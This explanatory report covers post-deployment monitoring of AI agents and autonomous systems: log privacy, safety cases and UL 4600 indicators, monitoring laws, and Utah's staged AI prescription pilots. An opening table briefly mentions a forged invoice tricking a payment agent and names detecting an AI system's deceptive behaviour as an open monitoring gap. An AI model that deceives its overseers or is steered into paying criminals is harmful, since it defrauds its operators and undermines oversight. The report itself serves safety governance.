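| Human factors | Do staff understand its proposals and check them properly? | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
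| Security | Could a forged invoice trick it into paying a criminal? | Detecting deceptive behaviour by the AI system |
| Compliance | Does it follow tax and privacy rules? | Complex, changing rules; little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | How are small suppliers affected if many companies use it? | No agreed measures of benefit; incident reports miss harm spread over many people |

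Other problems affect all six categories. There are no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and companies have little incentive to report incidents. Outside developers often can't see inside the models they use. Suppliers release new versions so quickly that a company may have to monitor a feature it has just received. Participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, a weakness that also limits public incident databases.

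Rao and colleagues recorded what practitioners find difficult but did not test which methods work. They also left basic questions open, including who should monitor agents and how often. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" For the invoice agent, a reasonable answer is to repeat the full set of tests whenever the model, instructions or tools change, and to grade a steady sample in between, because the mix of invoices can change without notice.

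### Cost and privacy

Repeated testing and diagnosis are both expensive. Running 200 test tasks eight times each takes 1,600 runs for every new version. Explaining 1,000 failures a week, at 27 minutes each, would take 11 or 12 people working full-time. Language models are cheaper, but Zhang and colleagues' most accurate method for long runs used about 149,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per failure, almost nine times as many as reading the record once. The method raised the share of correctly identified steps from 4% to 12%.

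An operator can save money by checking an agent's actions more closely when they could do more harm. If the agent makes payments, for example, simple rules can check every one at almost no cost. A grading model could review all large payments and a random 5% of small ones, and people could examine the cases it flags plus a few that it passes.

Detailed logs also create a privacy risk. The invoice agent's log would contain bank details, prices and perhaps employees' medical expenses. Rao and colleagues note that companies may not be legally allowed to share such logs without consent, and that timestamps and descriptions of an agent's activity can identify a user even without a name. Some developers publish only aggregated summaries of how people use their systems. Engineers can use these to see that failures have become more common, but not to trace an individual failure.

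Removing sensitive details from logs, or deleting the logs too soon, can destroy evidence of why an agent failed. If the company replaces every supplier's name with a random code, investigators can't see that the agent confused two similar names. If it deletes full logs after 30 days, the evidence will be gone when the supplier complains after six weeks. The company could encrypt the full logs, keep them for three months and let only investigators open them, and keep a shorter record of tool calls, software versions and rule violations for longer. The right retention period depends on how long failures usually take to surface, which the company can estimate from past complaints.

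## Keeping the safety argument and the permission to operate up to date

Tests, monitors, fleet statistics and incident reports all provide evidence for deciding whether the system may keep operating, and within what limits. Engineers connect this evidence to the decision with a safety case, also called an assurance case, which is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment.

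### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can turn out to be false, such as "the robot does not run into people". The argument explains why a larger claim must be true if the smaller claims under it are all true. Test results, proofs and field data support the smallest claims. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

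*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), supplies templates for such trees. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, and it is divided into two branches. One covers operation inside the operational domain, where engineers list the hazardous scenarios and show how the design deals with each. The other covers operation outside the domain, including whether the system recognises the boundary and how it limits the risk after crossing it. Under the guidance, engineers must also give a separate argument at weak points. For example, they must justify their belief that the list of hazards is complete enough.

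SACE's top claim covers the system's whole life, but all eight of its stages take place before release, so the evidence for that claim all comes from before the system enters operation. Hawkins and colleagues leave safety management during operation to other guidance. McDermid and Parsons (2023) address it in *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations*, where they argue that a site has to change its own safety management when an autonomous system arrives, because staff may get too close to the system or it may hit maintenance equipment.

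A safety case written at release goes out of date when the software, the surroundings or the use changes. In July 2025 Waymo might have argued from good evidence that its cars stayed stopped for school buses, but the August update would have undermined that argument. Updating a case by hand is slow. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of current practice which found that the work is mostly manual, costly and error-prone, and that engineers tend to overestimate how much of a case a change affects.

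### One claim, kept up to date

Suppose a hospital uses a robot to deliver medicines, and its safety case contains this claim: "The robot can stop before touching anyone who comes into view at least 1.5 metres ahead." The stopping distance is

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the robot's speed, t is the time it takes to detect the person and start braking, and a is how quickly it slows down. The claim rests on an assumption about each of these, and each assumption gets an indicator (something the hospital measures in service) and a threshold:

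| Assumption | Value in tests | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.4 m/s | Highest speed each day | No more than 1.5 m/s |
| Reaction time | 0.30 s | Longest delay each day | No more than 0.35 s |
| Braking | 1.5 m/s² | Weakest full braking each day, by ward | At least 1.2 m/s² |

With the test values, the robot stops in 1.07 metres. If all three quantities are at their thresholds at once, it stops in 1.46 metres, so the claim is still true. The engineers chose the thresholds to ensure this.

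One Monday, the braking indicator for one ward falls to 1.1 m/s². The robot would still stop in 1.31 metres at its usual speed and reaction time, so nobody is in immediate danger. But if its speed and reaction time both reached their thresholds, it would need 1.55 metres. The breach reopens the claim for that ward, meaning the hospital no longer treats it as established there.

The hospital immediately limits the robot to 1.2 m/s in that ward. At that speed, it stops in 1.07 metres even with the slowest permitted reaction. The engineers find that cleaners have switched to a new floor polish, and they fit wheels with more grip. After new braking tests, they close the claim again and record the new evidence, the date and the version of the robot it applies to. The robot keeps working in the rest of the hospital throughout.

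Indicators that count rare events need more care, because a single event may not be a breach. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) gives the example of a fleet whose safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. If the true rate is exactly at that limit, the chance of at least one incident in the first 50 million kilometres is 39%, so one incident is weak evidence of a breach. The chance of three or more is 1.4%, so three would be a good reason to re-examine the claim.

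### The indicators of UL 4600

Koopman and Kane's definition comes from work on UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. Under the standard, a safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, and it must be attached to a claim in the safety case. The rate at which a camera misses pedestrians is not an indicator by itself, since missing 1% may be fine if radar detects the people the camera misses. A measure of how smoothly a car takes corners is useful to the company, but it is a safety indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

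The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, such as collisions, from leading ones, such as unexpected activations of a fallback, which can give a warning before anyone is hurt. A company must not rely on lagging indicators alone. It must also record which version of the system each measurement came from and consider whether a software update calls for new indicators.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that a breached threshold shows that the claim is false, or at least that nobody can rely on it, but a claim can also be false while its indicator looks normal. Suppose a visitor steps out of a doorway 0.8 metres in front of the hospital robot, and the robot hits them. All three indicators are within their thresholds, and the claim about 1.5 metres is still true. The larger claim, that the robot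 does not run into people, was false because nobody had considered doorways.

The researchers, most of whom work for Volkswagen companies, list 11 ways in which a set of indicators could fail and propose eight "meta-indicators" to detect such failures. One raises an alarm when a loss occurs without any earlier breach at a lower level, as in the doorway collision. Another raises an alarm when the same indicator is breached again before anyone has finished analysing the last breach, which suggests that the safety team can't keep up. A third checks whether breaches continue after the company has responded to them. If they do, the company may have to tighten its restrictions or, in the extreme case, ground the fleet.

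These checks are sensible, but Ratiu and colleagues have not yet tried them on a real fleet. The first check also reveals a missing indicator only after a loss, so it helps a company learn from that loss but can't prevent it.

### A framework that updates the case automatically

Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a way to do much of this upkeep with software. Their framework has three phases:

1. Before release, engineers verify a model of the system and turn the results into an assurance case. They attach labels to each claim that name the assumption to watch, the monitor that will watch it and the effort needed to renew the evidence.
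2. During operation, one kind of monitor checks the assumptions and another tracks a confidence score for each claim. A violated assumption reopens the claim, as does a score below a set threshold, which is 0.95 in their example.
3. After an update or a persistent alarm, the engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They renew the evidence for the last two groups in an order that depends on cost and on how critical each claim is.

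The case study is a wheeled robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear storage facility. A safety controller between the navigation software and the motors slows the robot when radiation passes one limit and stops it at a higher one. The researchers modelled this design in two tools. They used the first to check logical properties, proving for example that the safety controller can never get stuck in a state with no way forward, and the second to calculate probabilities, such as the chance that the robot completes its mission.

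They also wrote a program that connects the second tool to the assurance case. When an engineer saves a changed list of properties, the program reruns the analysis and rebuilds the matching part of the argument. This removes the risk that someone copies a result incorrectly or forgets to.

The study demonstrated only the first phase. Engineers still have to link the first tool's results and add the labels by hand, and the study leaves the monitors, the confidence scores and the sorting of claims after an update to future work. The robot in the study also has no learned components. Nobody has therefore shown yet that the framework would reopen the right claim when something changes in the field.

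The model assumes a 1% chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone on each move, which gives a chance of at most 3.9% over a four-move mission. If the real figure were 2%, the chance could be as high as 7.8%. Only data from the robot's actual missions can correct this mistake, because rerunning the analysis would use the same 1%.

York's guidance, UL 4600 and this framework complement each other. SACE is the most detailed on what to argue before release, UL 4600 requires companies to keep measuring afterwards, and Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest how to link a measurement to the exact claim it affects. Zheng and colleagues similarly want engineers to number the versions of learned components' specifications and update them along with the model, its training data and the evidence from operation. They still consider certification over a system's whole life an unsolved problem.

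### Objections to indicators and thresholds

A company could choose thresholds that are easy to meet. If its cars brake hard 8 times per 1,000 miles, it can set the limit at 10 and never have a breach, or raise the limit to 15 after the first one. The hospital example suggests that, to prevent this, the engineers should derive each threshold from the claim before they see the field data. They should also record every later change and the reason for it, so that an outsider can redo the calculation.

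This works well for claims about braking distances but badly for the top-level claim that the system is safe enough, because no formula determines how many injuries per million miles are acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, and note that it depends on ethics, law and how people perceive risk. A company that sets this definition alone is deciding how much risk is acceptable for everyone who uses the road.

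The company that operates a system usually also writes the safety claims, collects the data and decides whether a breach is serious, and it loses money if it suspends service. Outside assessors can review the safety case, but they see only what the company shows them. Records that the company doesn't control are a stronger check. Police citations and school-bus camera footage, for instance, can contradict a claim that every internal indicator supports. Laws can also help by requiring companies to hand over raw data and punishing those that withhold it.

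A third worry is that evidence accumulates without changing any decision. A fleet can produce hundreds of charts a week, and a safety team can spend all its time describing them. To prevent this, the company can agree in advance what will happen at each threshold, who will do it and how soon. It can stop collecting an indicator for the safety case if nobody can name a value that would make the company restrict its service. A fixed response can be too crude for an unusual event, so managers need some freedom to depart from it, but they should have to explain their reasons in writing.

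### What the law requires after release

Laws differ in what they make companies monitor, who sees the results and what an authority can order:

| Rules | What the company must monitor or report | Who sees it | What authorities can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal vehicle law | Crashes above set levels of severity; safety defects | NHTSA, and the public with some details removed | A recall, further information, fines |
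| California permits | Collisions; police notices of traffic violations | The state's motor vehicle department | Limits on roads, conditions or fleet size; suspension |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Safety-relevant incidents in service | The authority that approved the vehicle type | Withdrawal of approval |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety information set by regulations | The government and its inspectors | Corrective action, fines, suspension |
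| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Performance over the system's lifetime | National market surveillance authorities | Corrective action, withdrawal, recall |
| US medical device law | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the public in part | A recall, further studies |
| EU medical device law | Planned surveillance of each device; serious incidents | National authorities and approved inspection bodies | Corrective action, withdrawal, recall |

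US federal law does not require a company to get a driverless car approved before release. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet existing safety standards, and NHTSA acts after release. An order that the agency issued in 2021 and amended in 2025 requires companies to report the more serious crashes within five days and many minor ones monthly. A company that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair it free of charge. If the company refuses, the agency can investigate and order a recall. Federal law does not require a safety case, so following UL 4600 is voluntary.

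California requires permission in advance, with separate permits for testing and for public service. The state can withdraw or restrict that permission quickly, as it did in November 2026 when it banned Waymo from driving on freeways. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it on to the motor vehicle department. This gives the regulator early warning of safety problems, because most violations don't end in a crash.

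UN Regulation No. 157 has been in force since 2021 in many countries outside the United States. It covers cars that can keep to their lane and drive themselves on motorways, with a driver ready to take over, so it does not cover driverless taxis. Manufacturers must show that they have a process for monitoring the system in service and must report critical incidents. In January 2026 a UN working group approved a draft of a much broader regulation on automated driving, which would require a safety case and monitoring in service. The new regulation can't take effect before 2027.

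Britain's law requires ministers to assess how authorised vehicles perform against published safety principles and to report on this every year. The principles must demand at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. Special inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame, and a company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information it should have disclosed. These provisions address the objection about self-judgement better than the other laws do, but the government is still writing the detailed regulations and aims to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

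Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring the kind of upkeep described above. Providers of high-risk AI systems must have a monitoring plan, collect performance data throughout each system's lifetime and use it to check that the system still complies with the Act. A separate article requires them to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These requirements were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Article 72 will not apply directly to driverless cars, which come under the EU's vehicle approval laws.

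Medical device regulators have gone furthest in approving changes before they happen. In the United States, the maker of an AI device can submit a plan that describes future modifications, the tests each one must pass and the criteria for passing. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those modifications without a new application. The FDA is in effect approving part of the safety argument for versions that don't exist yet. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

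Most of these laws rely heavily on reports of harm, which come only after the harm has occurred, and few require a company to show that its original safety argument still holds. An agent that pays invoices falls outside nearly all of these laws. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) observe in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that ways of governing such agents are only starting to emerge.

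### Oversight that loosens as evidence grows

A regulator can also begin with strict supervision and relax it as good results accumulate. Utah is trying this with AI-issued prescriptions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state approved a service from the company Nolla Health, which costs from $4.99 a month and writes first prescriptions for acne. It has three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026):

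| Stage | Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample every week |

The pilot ends on October 5, 2027. The AI works from photographs of the face and a set of clinical questions, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance. It treats adults, but not those with severe acne, and prescribes only creams and similar products.

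Suppose the physicians find no errors in the 500 cases of stage 2. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Among 100,000 later patients, that would be 600 wrong prescriptions. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free cases.

Whether 0.6% is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong treatment can do. A wrong acne cream usually causes irritation or does nothing, and the patient can stop using it. The same evidence would be far too weak for a blood thinner. Utah limits the treatments so tightly that it is reasonable to relax supervision after a few hundred patients, but a good result would not justify adding stronger drugs on the same schedule.

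A perfect record is also unlikely if every disagreement counts as an error. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. If they disagreed with 4%, stage 2 would produce about 20 disagreements. Many of these could be preferences between two suitable creams, so the reviewers need a rule, written beforehand, for deciding which ones are errors. Agreement doesn't prove that the AI was right, either. A physician who sees the same photographs may make the same mistake, and only a later examination of the patient would reveal it.

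Another Utah pilot, in which the company Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions, has explicit thresholds. A physician must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. After that, physicians check a random sample every month. The company must also send the state monthly figures on agreement, complaints and harm to patients. The thresholds are demanding. A system with a true disagreement rate of 4% would have only about a 3% chance of passing the first stage, and one with a rate of 1% would pass the second stage a little less than half the time.

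A decline in performance takes longer to notice once physicians check only a sample of prescriptions. Suppose a service issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, physicians review 50 of them, and an update raises the error rate to 2%. The chance that a week's sample contains no errors is 36%. The chance that four weeks of samples contain none is 2%, but by then about 80 patients have received a wrong prescription. A good plan would return to daily review after every significant update, until the new version has its own record.

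Nolla's contract with the state, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the service and bars it from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. The company must follow the safety protocol it proposed, and can share data with outside auditors the state has vetted. The agreement lasts 12 months and is not a state endorsement.

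Utah's Medical Licensing Board has objected to this approach before. In April 2026 it recommended suspending a pilot in which the company Doctronic used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, as reported in Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the 14 board members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Nolla consulted the board before launching.

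Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises several questions under federal law, including whether the service is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. If it is, the FDA could require separate evidence, whatever stage the service has reached in Utah.
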